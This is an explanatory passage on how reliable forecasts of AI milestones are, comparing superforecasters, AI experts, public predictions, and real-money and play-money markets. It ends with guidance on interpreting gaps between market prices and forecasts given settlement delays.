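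The accuracy of such forecasts at low probabilities is also hard to show, because testing them takes as many independent events as testing an exchange's prices. The best-known failure on an AI milestone comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier questions, gave a median chance of about 2% that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and its AI experts gave about 9%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but it is a reason not to assume that a market is wrong when its price differs from superforecasters' estimates.

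Public predictions by well-known people are an even poorer guide. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of them and judged that only the Olympiad gold medal prediction had come true. The four misses included predictions that AI would write 90% of code and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately collects the loudest claims, so the one-in-five success rate doesn't show how well AI forecasters do in general. Most such claims also come without a probability, so nobody can check their calibration.

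Play-money markets fall between the two. Manifold's traders don't risk real money, but a bet still ties up their balance, so the 2% could be too high for the same reason that a price in a real-money market could be.

When a market price and an unpaid forecast differ, the first thing to check is therefore whether their wording describes the same event. If it does, the next is whether the wait for settlement could explain the gap. A four-year wait could easily explain the difference between a market at 3% and a forecasting group at 1%. If the market is at 12%, the group is at 1% and the contract settles in seven months, the wait explains only about 2 of the 11 points. Most of the gap must then come from thin trading, the rules or a real difference of opinion.
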